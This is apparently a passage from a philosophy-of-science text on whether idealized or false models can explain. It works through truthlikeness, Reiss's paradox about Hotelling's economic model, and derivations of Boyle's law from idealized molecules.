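A premise can be very close to the truth and still lead to a conclusion that is far from it. Suppose a clock keeps its 100-centimetre pendulum swinging to 5 degrees on each side. The formula's error is only about one part in 2,100, but it adds up, and after about 35 minutes the formula puts the bob on the left when it is really on the right. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow much faster. Niiniluoto discusses an argument by Roman Frigg and colleagues that even the slightest flaw in a weather model's equations can ruin its forecasts. He replies, rightly, that short-term explanations are still possible. But he needs his second condition, that the conclusion be close to the explanandum, because the truthlikeness of the premises doesn't guarantee it.

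The opposite problem is a conclusion that is right by accident. If we squeeze the mole of carbon dioxide into about 0.06 litres, van der Waals's law gives a pressure of 414 bar, and so does the ideal gas law. At this density, the size of the molecules alone would raise the pressure to about 1,415 bar, but their attraction lowers it by about 1,001 bar. The ideal gas law ignores both effects, which happen to cancel. (Van der Waals's law is rather inaccurate for a gas this dense, but the cancellation is real enough.) It would be wrong to say that the pressure is 414 bar because the gas is nearly ideal. Yet the derivation seems to meet both of Niiniluoto's conditions, since its conclusion is almost exact and the ideal gas law is, in general, a truthlike description of gases.

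He could answer that the ideal gas law is not truthlike *for gases this dense*. That seems right, but it means that a theory's overall closeness to the truth doesn't settle whether it explains a particular fact. We have to ask whether it is close to the truth about what produced that fact. Ptolemy's astronomy raises the same problem, since it predicted the positions of the planets fairly well using circles that do not exist. If truthlikeness is a matter of the whole theory, enough correct positions might make up for the false claims about circles.

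Some idealizations are not close to the truth. The standard theory of boiling assumes infinitely many molecules, because only then do its equations give a perfectly sharp change from liquid to vapour. A litre of water contains about $3 \times 10^{25}$ molecules, and no finite number is close to infinity. Niiniluoto replies that a theory may be truthlike as a whole even if one of its assumptions is wildly false. This is plausible if a very large finite system behaves almost exactly like an infinite one in the respects that matter, but that has to be shown.

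The pendulum raises a similar difficulty. According to Wayne, many philosophers allow idealized explanations only if the premises are approximately true and physicists could in principle correct them step by step. Galileo took air resistance to be proportional to the bob's speed, and physicists can solve the resulting equation exactly. But the resistance also depends partly on the square of the speed, and then no exact solution is available. Ordinary approximations go wrong over long periods. A special method works, but it assumes that the swing changes only slowly, which physicists know from watching pendulums and not from the equation. Wayne concludes that even Galileo's pendulum fails the philosophers' test and that the test is too strict. Niiniluoto has a good answer, which is that an equation with the right air resistance is closer to the truth than one without it, even if nobody can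 solve it and the derivation therefore fails.

How close a theory is to the truth depends on the language used to describe the world. The philosopher David Miller showed this in the 1970s with an example about the weather. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" has one mistake and "cold, dry and still" has three. Miller then calls weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first description becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", with three mistakes, and the second becomes "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan", with only one. The order has reversed, though both descriptions mean the same as before. Niiniluoto's definition is explicitly relative to a language, so he can accept this result, but he then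 needs some reason to prefer one language to another.

Whether an inexact law is good enough for an explanation usually depends on the question someone has asked. If we want to know why a pendulum takes two seconds and not four, the simple formula is close enough, since a period of four seconds would need a pendulum four times as long. But if we ask why a clock loses about 40 seconds a day when its pendulum swings to 5 degrees instead of hardly moving, the formula can't answer that question, because it implies that the width of the swing makes no difference. The error we could ignore in the first case is now what we want to explain. Niiniluoto reports a proposal by Frank Hindriks that fits such cases. We derive one result from the idealized theory and another from the corrected theory, and the correction explains why the second result occurs *rather than* the first.

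Once we know how much error the question allows, we often don't need the notion of truthlikeness. The claim "The period is within 1 per cent of the formula" is true, so it satisfies R4. The two approaches disagree when nobody can state the margin of error. Niiniluoto can say that Galileo explained the periods of his pendulums with a law that was close to the truth. A defender of R4 has to say that Galileo had only part of an explanation, unless he meant only that the law holds roughly, which is true but too vague to deduce a period from.

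## False economic models: three claims that cannot all hold

Physicists know how far the pendulum formula is from the truth. Economists often explain things with models that nobody can put a margin of error on. The philosopher of economics Julian Reiss (2012), in *The explanation paradox*, pointed out that three claims about such models are widely held, although they contradict one another:

1. The models that economists use are false.
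2. These models are explanatory all the same.
3. An account explains something only if it is true.

If a model is false and only true accounts explain, it doesn't explain anything. Any two of the claims therefore rule out the third, provided all three are about the same models. Uskali Mäki, in *On a paradox of truth*, complains that Reiss never says whether he means all economic models or only some. If some were false and others explained, there would be no contradiction. It is safer to consider a single model, and Reiss's main example is the one Harold Hotelling published in 1929 to show why competitors resemble each other.

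Reiss thinks each claim has good support. Hotelling's model misdescribes real markets in almost every way. Yet economists treat it as explanatory, and it feels explanatory to people who have learned it, who start to notice "Hotelling situations all over the place". The third claim, that explanations must be true, is Hempel's R4 applied to models. Its support is that most philosophers think explaining an event means citing its causes, and a false story about causes doesn't cite them.

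### Two sellers on a beach

In the simplest version of the model, sunbathers are spread evenly along a beach 100 metres long. Two people sell the same ice cream at the same fixed price, and every sunbather buys one from the nearer seller. If seller A stands at $a$ metres and seller B further along at $b$, A serves everyone up to the halfway point between them, $(a+b)/2$. Each metre that A moves towards B therefore gains A half a metre of beach, since the people behind A still buy from A because B is further away.

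| A stands at | B stands at | A serves | B serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 75 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| 35 m | 75 m | 55 m | 45 m |
| 35 m | 65 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| 45 m | 65 m | 55 m | 45 m |
| 45 m | 55 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| 50 m | 50 m | 50 m | 50 m |

They stop at 50 metres, because a seller who moved back to 40 metres would serve only 45 metres of beach. Neither sells more than at the start, but the average walk for an ice cream has doubled from 12.5 metres to 25.

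Hotelling thought this happened widely. Position on the line can also stand for a feature of a product, such as the sourness of cider, and he concluded that buyers everywhere face "an excessive sameness". His examples included crowded business districts in American cities, brands of cider, and the Republican and Democratic parties.

The model assumes that the market is a line with no width, that there are only two sellers, and that their goods cost nothing to make. It also assumes that buyers are evenly spread and buy the same amount whatever it costs them, that the cost of travel is proportional to distance, and that each seller expects the other to stay put. Aydinonat and Köksal (2019), in *Explanatory Value in Context*, describe how economists found that the result depends on several of these assumptions. For instance, with three sellers at 49, 50 and 51 metres, the middle one serves only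 one metre of beach and would do far better at 48, so the three never settle. If nobody will walk more than 25 metres, two sellers who start at 50 both gain by moving back out to 25 and 75.

Fixed prices are a simplification from later textbooks. Hotelling let the sellers choose their prices as well, and in 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and two colleagues proved that his argument was invalid. Suppose sellers A and B stand at 49 and 51 metres, and people will walk an extra metre to save a penny. If A cuts the price by three pence, A takes the whole beach, since even the people beyond B will walk two more metres to save three pence. B then undercuts A, and so on. Once prices are close to zero, a seller earns more by charging the people on their own side a little extra, so prices never settle. D'Aspremont and his colleagues also showed that stable prices are possible if the cost of travel rises with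 the square of the distance, but then the sellers move as far apart as they can.

### One influence at a time

Mäki denies that models like Hotelling's have to be false. An experimenter studies one influence by physically keeping out the others, and Mäki thinks economists do the same by making assumptions. A model can then be true of the influence it isolates, even though the assumptions that isolate it are false.

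Reiss objected that Hotelling's assumptions don't work in this way. Galileo removed the effect of air resistance by imagining a body falling without air. But putting the sellers on a line doesn't remove the effect of geography, and making travel costs proportional to distance doesn't remove the effect of those costs. Reiss added that since the result depends on the whole set of assumptions, we don't know where in the model to look for the truth.

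Mäki answered that the line removes the other two dimensions, and that proportional costs remove congestion, the cost of loading and every other factor except distance. He also accused Reiss of changing the subject from whether a model can be true to whether anyone can tell that it is. In *The explanation paradox redux*, Reiss (2013) replied that Mäki and others who defend such models still have no criterion for separating the claims we should believe from those we can ignore.

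In the case of the beach, we can separate them. Suppose again that nobody walks more than 25 metres. If A moves from 25 to 35 metres while B stays at 75, A still wins 5 metres of beach from B but now loses 10 metres at the far end. The gain is the same as before, but the loss outweighs it. So the assumption that everybody buys removes the loss of distant customers. The claim that a seller who moves towards a rival with the same price wins customers between them is true with or without that assumption.

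This supports Mäki, but it doesn't imply that Hotelling's model explains why the shops in a particular street stand side by side. The model explains that only if the pull is at work there and is stronger than whatever drives shops apart, and we need evidence about the street to show that it is. Mäki can accept this, since he argues only that such models *might* be true.

His answer works better in physics. As he notes, a model that treats the planets as points can explain facts about the solar system, and it wouldn't explain them any better if the planets shrank. Newton proved that a uniform sphere attracts bodies outside it exactly as if all its mass were at its centre. Economists have no comparable theorem showing that Hotelling's assumptions are harmless.

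Biology has a model very like Hotelling's. In 1971 W. D. Hamilton imagined frogs around the edge of a pond where a snake is about to surface and eat the nearest one. A frog is safer in a narrow gap between two others than in a wide one, so the frogs keep jumping into narrow gaps and end up in heaps. No real pond is like this, but close neighbours may make real animals safer, and biologists can look for this effect by watching which animals predators take.

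Hausman (2013), in *Paradox postponed*, puts the burden of proof on Reiss. Hausman thinks there is a paradox only if economic models explain despite not being approximately true, failing to identify the causes and misdescribing how those causes work. He finds no reason in Reiss's paper to believe that such models explain anything.

### The feeling of having explained something

In *It's Just a Feeling*, Alexandrova and Northcott deny that economic models explain anything. They agree with Reiss that the models don't satisfy any current theory of explanation. The models don't include the well-supported laws that Hempel's theory requires, and because they are false, they don't identify actual causes.

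Alexandrova and Northcott also reject Mäki's defence, because they see no evidence that the models isolate anything. If the models did, economists could add what they know about other influences and predict outcomes, as physicists do with Galileo's law. Their test case is auction design, where mistakes are obvious and expensive. In theory, open auctions lead to a more efficient outcome by helping bidders learn from each other. But this can fail if the designers introduce even a small detail that the model leaves out, such as two items that are worth more together than separately. Careful designers therefore don't trust the models on their own. The successful auctions raised much more money than before, and Alexandrova and Northcott argue that what explains this is causal hypotheses that experimenters had tested, and that the models only inspired those hypotheses.

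Alexandrova and Northcott suggest that so many economists feel the models explain because a model can make an outcome less surprising without identifying its cause, and because people are good at inventing explanations after the fact. Training may also matter, since there is evidence that people who study game theory begin to see social life as a set of games. They also mention the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who sees the "aha" feeling as a reward that evolved to make people form theories and compares it to orgasm. Neither feeling guarantees the result it evolved to promote. Still, they count the "aha" feeling as weak evidence.

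Rosenberg (2025), in *Solving the explanation paradox*, argues more specifically that evolution has wired humans to accept explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, and that models of rational choice rely on this habit in situations where it doesn't work well. This fits the beach example, where it seems obvious that A wants customers and expects B to stay put. But the origin of a conviction doesn't show that it is wrong, and ice-cream sellers really do want customers. So Rosenberg also has to show that the models fail as explanations, and he holds that they don't satisfy "any reasonable criteria" for a scientific explanation.

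Reiss replied that Alexandrova and Northcott beg the question by assuming that explanations must be causal. This is a strange complaint from him, because he used the causal account of explanation to argue that only true accounts explain. If he can't assume that explanations must be causal, he needs another argument for the truth requirement.

One of their arguments goes too far. They say that a tiny change, making travel costs rise with the square of distance instead of with distance itself, reverses Hotelling's result, so we must understand the result less well than we thought. The result does reverse if the sellers also choose their prices. But if prices are equal and fixed, the change makes no difference, because people still go to the nearer seller. This may be the case most people have in mind when the model seems obvious to them.

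Alexandrova and Northcott don't intend their denial to apply to physics. They accept frictionless planes because models of this kind lead to successful predictions and interventions. But frictionless planes still don't exist, so Reiss's problem comes up again. Aydinonat's *The puzzle of model-based explanation* lists several nearly identical puzzles that philosophers have raised about other sciences. Anyone who thinks that models in physics explain must either give up the truth requirement or say, like Mäki, that the models are true in the respects that matter. The falsehood of an economic model is then not enough to show that it identifies no causes, and the argument has to rest on the lack of evidence. Alexandrova and Northcott are more comfortable with biology, where some philosophers already hold that idealized models don't explain anything themselves but inspire research that does.

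### Worlds that could be real

The economist Robert Sugden (2013), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, keeps the claims that economic models are false and that they explain, and gives up the claim that only true accounts explain. He regards a model as a description of an imaginary world. It is "credible" if the world could be like that, given what we think we know about the laws that govern events. In the case of the beach, his pattern of inference goes like this:

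- In the model world, competition makes sellers cluster.
- Competition operates in the real world.
- Sellers cluster in the real world.
- Therefore, there is some reason to believe that competition makes sellers cluster in the real world.

The more similar the two worlds are, the stronger this reason is. Reiss objected that what economists find credible depends on their education and on their taste for mathematics and rational choice, which have no essential connection to whether a model explains. Sugden answered that credibility is only one kind of similarity and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to explain. But he accepts that judgments of similarity are partly subjective. An economist who thinks people mostly choose rationally will find a rational-choice model more like the real world than an economist who thinks people follow rules of thumb will, so the model may explain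 something to the first but not to the second. Sugden is inclined to call explanatoriness "ultimately a psychological notion", and he thinks that anyone who wants a further reason why a model "genuinely" explains is asking one question too many. Reiss still wants to know what makes the models explanatory.

Suppose two competing ice-cream sellers both stand at 50 metres, but only because the steps down to the beach are there. All three of Sugden's premises are true, and the model world is as similar to this beach as to any other. Yet competition is not why the sellers are standing together, and nobody who knew about the steps would say Hotelling's model explained it. Sugden can correctly reply that the premises gave *some* reason for the conclusion. But the conclusion is a claim about the real beach, and it explains where the sellers stand only if it is true. Sugden has described how a false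 model can lead someone to an explanation, but he hasn't given a case in which the explanation itself is false.

The same thing can happen in other sciences. Sugden notes that his view is close to Ronald Giere's account of scientific explanation in general, in which scientists look for similarities between their models and the world. But real frogs may bunch together because one side of the pond is warmer, even if they look very much like the frogs in Hamilton's model. Ptolemy's astronomy, which used circles that do not exist, is a similar case.

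### Are the models only potential explanations?

In *Genuineness resolved*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) argues that some economic models may be true, and that many others are meant to show only how something could happen. If we go further and read "explanatory" in Reiss's list as "potentially explanatory", the contradiction disappears, because a potential explanation need not be true.

Whether this solves the problem depends on what economists claim. If they claim only that competition could make shops cluster, there was never a paradox. But if they say that Hotelling's model explains why shops *do* cluster, this reading implies that they are wrong, as Alexandrova and Northcott said. Sugden thinks this reading only postpones the problem, because economics as a whole is supposed to explain real events and he can't see what later models could have that the simple ones lack. One possible answer is evidence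 about particular markets, but that is an addition to the model.

The reading also fits Hempel's definition badly. A potential explanation has to be a valid argument, and Hotelling's original argument was not, though the version with fixed prices is. People also usually list potential explanations in the hope that one of them is true. A detective drops a suspect after proving that he was in another city. By the same standard, economists would have to drop the model as a whole, because they know from the start that no market is a line without width. They can keep a narrower claim, such as that sellers stand close together because each wants the customers in between, but they need something like Mäki's idea of isolation to get that claim from the model.

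Hotelling's model has one use for which its falsehood hardly matters. Aydinonat and Köksal argue that it was valuable because it enlarged the "menu of possible explanations" and challenged what economists had presumed about the benefits of profit-seeking. A single possible counterexample is enough to refute the belief that competition must put sellers where they are most convenient for buyers, and the beach is one even if no real beach is like it.

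*Explanation Paradox in Economics* (Chu 2026) argues that economic models are partly true, each from its own perspective, and that partly true accounts can explain. To explain inflation, for example, economists may need separate models of the money supply, demand, production costs and expectations. This is reasonable, but Chu also says that such models provide only possible explanations, which is a different claim. If rising costs caused some of the inflation, a model that correctly describes their effect gives part of the actual explanation.

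Çevik (2025), in *How Could Models in Economics Possibly Provide ‘How-Actually’ Explanations?*, makes that stronger claim for some models. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 and could charge about $7,000 for it because it had little competition. Then Compaq, Dell and others entered the market, and prices and profits fell. Economists explain this with the textbook model of perfect competition, in which new firms increase supply and drive down the price. Çevik admits that no real market meets the model's assumptions but holds that it still gives an actual, though partial, explanation. Cheaper chips also lowered the price of computers in those years, but they lowered IBM's costs too, so they don't explain why its profits shrank. If Çevik has the facts right, profits shrank because competitors took away IBM's power to charge high prices, and that can be true even if competition was never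 perfect.

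## How idealized models might explain without false premises

Physicists know what the standard model of a gas leaves out and can calculate how much each omission matters, whereas nobody can calculate how far a real market departs from Hotelling's beach. Gases are therefore a good test of whether someone can explain a fact with a model full of false assumptions and still meet R4.

The fact is a law that Robert Boyle published in 1662. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas times its volume is constant, so a gas squeezed into half the space pushes twice as hard on its container. Like Galileo's law, this is only nearly true. At 300 kelvin, a mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres has a pressure about 0.5 per cent lower than the ideal gas law implies, and in half a litre the shortfall is about 20 per cent. So the explanandum should be something like this:

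At 300 kelvin, the pressure of a mole of carbon dioxide times its volume stays within 1 per cent of a fixed value as long as the volume is at least 25 litres.

### Molecules that never meet

The usual derivation starts with $N$ molecules of mass $m$ in a cubical box of side $L$ and volume $V = L^3$. One of the molecules moves towards the right-hand wall at speed $v_x$.

1. It hits the wall, crosses the box, comes back and hits the wall again after $2L/v_x$ seconds. *This is false.* It assumes that molecules are points, exert no forces on one another and never collide.
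2. At each hit it bounces back at the same speed, which gives the wall a momentum of $2mv_x$. *This is false too.* Real walls are rough, and a molecule often sticks for a moment and leaves at a different speed.
3. Dividing the momentum by the time gives an average force of $mv_x^2/L$. Dividing that by the wall's area, $L^2$, gives a pressure of $mv_x^2/V$. This step is only arithmetic.
4. Adding up all the molecules gives $PV = N\,\overline{mv_x^2}$, where the bar means an average.
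5. At temperature $T$ that average is $kT$, where $k$ is a constant of nature, however large the box is. This is very nearly true of real gases. So $PV = NkT$, which doesn't change unless the temperature does.

Jones says in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that the ideal gas law is exactly true of a gas of point masses that don't interact. No real gas fits this description. In the derivation of the law, a molecule crosses a ten-centimetre box thousands of times a second without hitting another. In ordinary air, a molecule hits another about seven billion times a second and travels some 70 millionths of a millimetre between collisions.

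This makes it hard to defend the assumption as approximately true. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, contrast it with saying that it is three o'clock when it is 3:01. That is close enough, but "the molecules don't interact" isn't close in a similar sense, because more than a few of them do. They also call the assumption internally inconsistent, since a gas needs some interaction between its molecules to settle at a definite temperature. That goes a little too far, because the molecules could settle by exchanging energy with a more realistic wall, or they could have had the right speeds from the start.

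Some textbooks use a less idealized model, like the one discussed in *Gender in the Substance of Chemistry, Part 1*, which lets molecules collide as long as the collisions are brief, infrequent and elastic. But philosophers argue about the version without collisions, which is the harder test.

### False on purpose

In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens asks us to imagine a completely accurate model of a gas, though nobody builds one in practice. A physicist then falsely sets the size of the molecules and the long-range forces between them to zero. The altered model still yields Boyle's law. On Strevens's view, the physicist is telling her audience something true, that the falsified details don't help explain the law. Points can't collide, so by treating molecules as points she conveys that collisions contribute nothing to the explanation.

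If Strevens is right, we can write out what she conveys without the falsehood:

- A gas consists of a great many molecules moving in all directions, and its pressure is the effect of their striking the walls.
- At a given temperature, they strike equally hard on average whatever the volume.
- Collisions between the molecules make no difference to the relation between pressure and volume.

Whether a detail makes a difference depends on the question. Crooked Timber's *Idealisations in Economics* credits Strevens with the point that collisions greatly affect how fast a gas spreads from an open container. If molecules never collided, the smell of perfume would cross a five-metre room in a few hundredths of a second, but because they do collide, it takes weeks in perfectly still air.

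The third sentence on the list is a problem because collisions and forces do make a difference to the relation between pressure and volume, of about 0.5 per cent in the large container and 20 per cent in the small one. If the sentence is false, Strevens has replaced one false premise with another. He would have to reply that he is explaining the *approximately* inverse relation of pressure and volume in a *dilute* gas, which is how he describes Boyle's law himself. The third sentence should then say that with 25 litres or more per mole, the size of the molecules and the forces between them change the pressure by less than 1 per cent. This is true, and explaining the approximate relation requires no stronger premise.

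The objection about equilibrium comes up here too. Collisions bring a gas to a steady temperature, so they seem to be part of the reason it obeys Boyle's law. But the law is about gases that already have a steady temperature, so someone who asks why it holds takes the steady temperature for granted. Collisions help explain how a gas reaches that temperature, which is a separate question.

Chris Pincock, who defended the truth condition in 2021, argues instead that a scientist who uses a proposition she knows to be false usually isn't describing anything with it. She may be using it to settle how to interpret the model's equations, or which phenomenon she is explaining. "Let the molecules be points" is then more like "let $x$ be the price" than like "the molecules are points". She asserts nothing about carbon dioxide by writing it, so it can't be a false premise about the gas.

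Pincock adds that people who explain something with a model usually mean to stay agnostic about its finer details. In the case of Boyle's law, the explanans might include this sentence:

The molecules are so thinly spread that the position of one hardly affects where the others are, whatever their size and shape and whatever forces they exert.

It is the true part of the claim that the molecules don't interact, and it is enough to derive a very close approximation to the law. Pincock, as quoted in Spagnesi's *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, requires every idealization to be "partially true" in something like this way, and he requires "a wholly true derivation" of the result that uses these partial truths.

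A physicist can know that molecules collide and still be agnostic about it in her explanation, because leaving something out of an explanation doesn't imply having no opinion about it. Similarly, someone who explains that the teaspoon melted because it was made of Wood's alloy can leave out the pattern on the handle, even while looking at it. Leaving something out also protects an explanation from mistakes about it. Nineteenth-century physicists were badly wrong about what molecules are made of, but those mistakes don't count against their explanation of Boyle's law if they made no claim about molecular composition in giving it.

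The explainer cannot leave everything about the forces open, though. If she says nothing about them, her explanation applies equally to the gas in 25 litres and the gas in half a litre, and the law fails badly at the smaller volume. She has to claim that the forces, whatever they are, have little effect at the lower density. Pincock can accept that, since she can hold a definite view about how much the forces matter without taking a view on what they are. But his explanans then contains nearly the same premise as Strevens's, and the two accounts differ mainly over what the physicist is doing when she says something false.

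### The model as a means

Instead of looking for truth in the idealizations, Lawler and Sullivan, in *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, distinguish two kinds of explanation that they think philosophers have confused. In a *model explanation*, the core content of the model is identical to the core of the explanation. In a *model-induced explanation*, building or using the model plays a decisive part in reaching the explanation, but the explanation itself may not mention anything in the model. A false model threatens R4 only if it is the explanation, and they find that it never is in the well-known cases they examine.

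One of these cases is about honeybees, which often fly home with their honey stomachs only partly full. Biologists explain this by saying that bees maximize energy efficiency, not the rate at which they take in energy, and that visiting more flowers would make them less efficient. They reached this conclusion with a model that assumes an arbitrarily large population, generations that don't overlap and constant selection. The model's predictions closely matched the behavior of real bees, while the predictions of rival models didn't. The explanation includes none of the three assumptions.

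For Boyle's law, the explanation that someone might reach by working with the model is short:

> If we halve the volume of a thin gas and keep its temperature the same, each cubic centimetre contains twice as many molecules. About twice as many therefore strike each square centimetre of wall in a second, and on average they strike as hard as before, so the pressure nearly doubles.

No premise here says that molecules are points or that they never collide.

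Spagnesi raises a difficulty for views like this. An unreliable astrological model could yield true explanations by luck, and if a model only has to yield true explanations, the astrologer's model is as good as the physicist's. Spagnesi therefore adds that scientists must use a model as a standard and systematically compare real cases with it. Chemists do this when they measure how far each gas departs from the ideal gas law and look for patterns in the departures.

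This is a good reason to think better of physicists than of astrologers, but it doesn't show that the lucky explanation fails to explain. If the astrologer's model leads him to the statement about molecules and walls quoted above, he has stated why the pressure nearly doubles, even though he has no good reason to believe it. Hempel drew the same distinction between the truth of an explanation and the evidence for it.

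Lawler and Sullivan's move has a drawback, which the bee example shows. "They maximize energy efficiency" may explain why bees leave the flowers early, but it doesn't explain why evolution produced efficient bees. To explain that, biologists needed to assume an enormous population and constant selection. If we remove the model, we lose this second explanation too, unless someone can give a true one. A defender of R4 should admit that biologists have explained the behaviour by citing efficiency, but have so far given only a potential explanation of the efficiency.

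Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, apply a similar idea to gases in much more detail. Their subject is understanding, which Khalifa had argued in a 2017 book requires belief in an approximately true explanation. They hold that the falsehoods in a model are only convenient, because they make calculations easier and draw attention to what matters. To show this for a given case, they look for a more accurate derivation of the same result. If there is one, and the idealization helped only where it agreed with that derivation, then its falsity contributed nothing to anyone's understanding.

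For gases, the more accurate derivation uses the *virial equation*:

$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \dots$$

In the virial equation, $PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V^2 + \dots$, keeping only the 1 on the right gives the ideal gas law. $B$ corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, $C$ for triplets, and so on, and physicists can derive each correction from assumptions about the forces between molecules. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, $B$ is about −0.12 litres. In 25 litres, $B/V$ is therefore about −0.005, and the later terms are far smaller. The equation and these values make up the explanans, and they entail that $PV$ is within 1 per cent of $NkT$. The premises include collisions and forces, and we can see from the small corrections why these hardly affect the result.

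Doyle and colleagues, including Khalifa himself, had earlier used the same equation to argue the opposite. They pointed out that the corrections vanish only if the volume and the number of molecules are infinite. The accurate derivation would then need its own idealization, and one falsehood would replace another. But we need infinite volume only to derive Boyle's law *exactly*, and the exact law is false. To show that the law holds to within 1 per cent, the corrections need only total less than 1 per cent, which they do in a 25-litre container.

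The physicist could also object that without the simple model she would never have noticed that collisions are irrelevant, so the falsehood did help her to understand. Sullivan and Khalifa answer by imagining people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases only by pretending that the molecules are a community that has banished Einstein. The pretence helps them, but it would be strange to conclude that it has any value as knowledge. What helps a person to notice a truth varies with the person, and it need not be among the reasons why the truth holds. This is a fair answer about explanation, but it is more doubtful about understanding, because understanding is something people have, and what helps them get it may matter more.

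### Reading a model with a key

When two villages are three centimetres apart on a map with a scale of one centimetre to the kilometre, readers take them to be three kilometres apart, because they read the map by its scale. In *Mirrors without warnings*, Frigg and Nguyen (2019) think scientific models work similarly. They describe three claims that can't all be correct: that only truths are acceptable as knowledge, that we must take the claims of science literally, and that much acceptable science is literally false. Frigg and Nguyen reject the second claim, while Catherine Elgin rejects the first.

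On their view, people who use a model need a *key* that turns facts about the model into claims about the real system. For Boyle's law, a key might work like this:

| In the model | In carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, with 25 litres or more per mole |
|---|---|
| Pressure times volume is exactly constant | It stays within 1 per cent of a fixed value |
| The molecules are points | They fill less than a thousandth of the container |
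| They never collide or attract one another | Their interactions change the pressure by less than 1 per cent |
| They bounce off the wall at the same speed | They leave the wall at the same speeds, on average, as they arrive |

Every entry on the right is true, and the last three can serve as premises.

If we may choose the key after learning the right answer, it is hard to see how any model could be false. For example, if we read the phlogiston theory's "gives off phlogiston" as "takes up oxygen" and "air full of phlogiston" as "air short of oxygen", a surprising amount of eighteenth-century chemistry comes out true.

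The reply has to be that a model's users determine its key, the rule for translating the model into claims about the world. Chemists who wrote about phlogiston believed in it and didn't take themselves to be describing oxygen, which Lavoisier had yet to name. Physicists who treat molecules as points have never believed that molecules are points. So what each group meant by its claims doesn't depend on what was discovered later. But this reply works only when users have a key in mind that is definite enough to be wrong. Economists who use Hotelling's model don't take it literally either, and few could say what range of real streets it is supposed to describe, or how closely.

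### Deciding afterwards what the model was about

Strevens and Pincock face the same worry, that anyone who wants to save a false statement can find a weaker truth nearby and claim that this is what the statement meant. Lawler and Sullivan discuss oceanographers who explain regular waves with a model of an infinitely deep ocean. Yasha Rohwer and Collin Rice propose to read the assumption as the claim that the ocean is deep enough for its exact depth not to matter. Lawler and Sullivan have no objection to including this claim in the explanation, but they object to adding it to the model, because modellers leave their models unchanged even when they know that the idealizations are false.

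This settles where the sentence goes, but not whether it was a retreat. A reasonable test is whether someone could state it before making the measurements and be wrong. The sentence about the ocean passes. When water is deeper than about half the distance between crests, the bottom changes the speed of the waves by less than about 0.2 per cent, and anyone with a wave tank can check this. The claim about gases also passes, because it is false for butane, whose molecules attract each other more strongly. Butane's shortfall at 25 litres is about 3 per cent, so a physicist who had put the margin at 1 per cent for every gas would have been wrong.

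### Models that don't come apart

So far, each defence has separated something true from something false. Rice argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (2019) that this is usually impossible. The strategy assumes that the relevant features of the real system can be separated from the irrelevant ones, that the model's accurate parts can be separated from its inaccurate parts, and that the accurate parts match the relevant features while the inaccurate ones distort only what is irrelevant. Mäki's view that models isolate one influence depends on assumptions like these, as does the idea that an idealization is harmless because it falsifies only details that make no difference. Rice holds in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (2018) that idealized models distort their subjects as a whole.

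The derivation of Boyle's law shows what he means. In its first step, a molecule returns to the wall after $2L/v_x$ seconds. No molecule in any real gas does this, but we can't remove the false assumption because later steps use the number it gives. Strevens's description of a physicist who switches off an irrelevant detail makes the assumption sound easier to remove than it is.

But we can replace the step. Instead of following one molecule around the box, consider only what happens next to the wall. If each cubic centimetre contains $n$ molecules, then in each second the number that reach a square centimetre of wall depends only on $n$ and on their speeds. It doesn't matter whether they have come from the far side of the box or from a collision a ten-thousandth of a millimetre away. The arriving molecules bring momentum, and the departing ones push off as they leave. Together they give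 a pressure of $n\,\overline{mv_x^2}$. The premises are now these:

- The pressure comes from the momentum that molecules deliver when they reach the wall and when they leave it.
- The molecules are spread almost evenly through the container and move equally in all directions, so this momentum gives a pressure close to $(N/V)\,\overline{mv_x^2}$.
- At temperature $T$, the average of $mv_x^2$ is very nearly $kT$, whatever the volume.
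- With at least 25 litres per mole, the slight unevenness, the forces between molecules and every other departure from $NkT/V$ together change the pressure by less than 1 per cent.

It follows that pressure times volume stays within 1 per cent of $NkT$. This version allows molecules to collide any number of times and the walls to be as rough as they really are. It also gives a reason why collisions don't matter much, which the original derivation didn't. Collisions change which molecules arrive at the wall, but hardly change how many arrive or how fast they are moving.

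The explanation depends heavily on the last premise, which needs evidence besides the fact that gases obey Boyle's law, or it would just assume what it is meant to explain. Physicists can estimate the corrections from the forces between molecules, as in the virial equation, and they can learn about those forces from other measurements, such as how easily a gas flows.

Rice has harder cases than this one. Physicists can model a flowing liquid as a set of points that move in only six directions on a grid of hexagons. The model reproduces the parabolic flow of water through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the sides. It would be hopeless to search its assumptions for the accurate ones. Rice explains why such models work by appealing to *universality*, the fact that systems with very different parts can behave alike on a large scale. He and Robert Batterman argue that the hexagonal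 points and the real liquid share a few very general features, such as the conservation of momentum, and that most other details are irrelevant.

That justifies using the model, as Lawler and Sullivan say, but it doesn't explain the parabola. A physicist can explain it by saying that the liquid at the wall stays still and that friction between neighbouring layers is proportional to how fast they slide past each other. The parabola follows from these premises for slow, steady flow, and they are true of water within suitable margins. They aren't part of the hexagonal model, so it doesn't matter that the model has no accurate parts to extract.

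Rice's objection is therefore strong against the view that a model explains through its accurate parts. It doesn't count against R4, which requires the explanans to be true no matter how scientists found it. Spagnesi in fact counts Rice among the leading defenders of the view that scientists use distorted models to obtain true information, in Rice's case about how changing one thing would change another. But if scientists have only the distorted model and don't know how to replace its premises, a follower of Hempel has to say that they don't yet have the explanation, however well the model works.

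### Is this still R4?

For Boyle's law, the four premises about the wall are true without qualification, so they satisfy R4 as Hempel wrote it. Each "nearly" and "almost" is either vague enough to be correct or covered by the 1 per cent margin in the last premise. Newton's mechanics is false, but the margin also covers its error, which is a few parts in a trillion at these speeds. The conclusion follows from the premises, so R1 does not need to be relaxed either.

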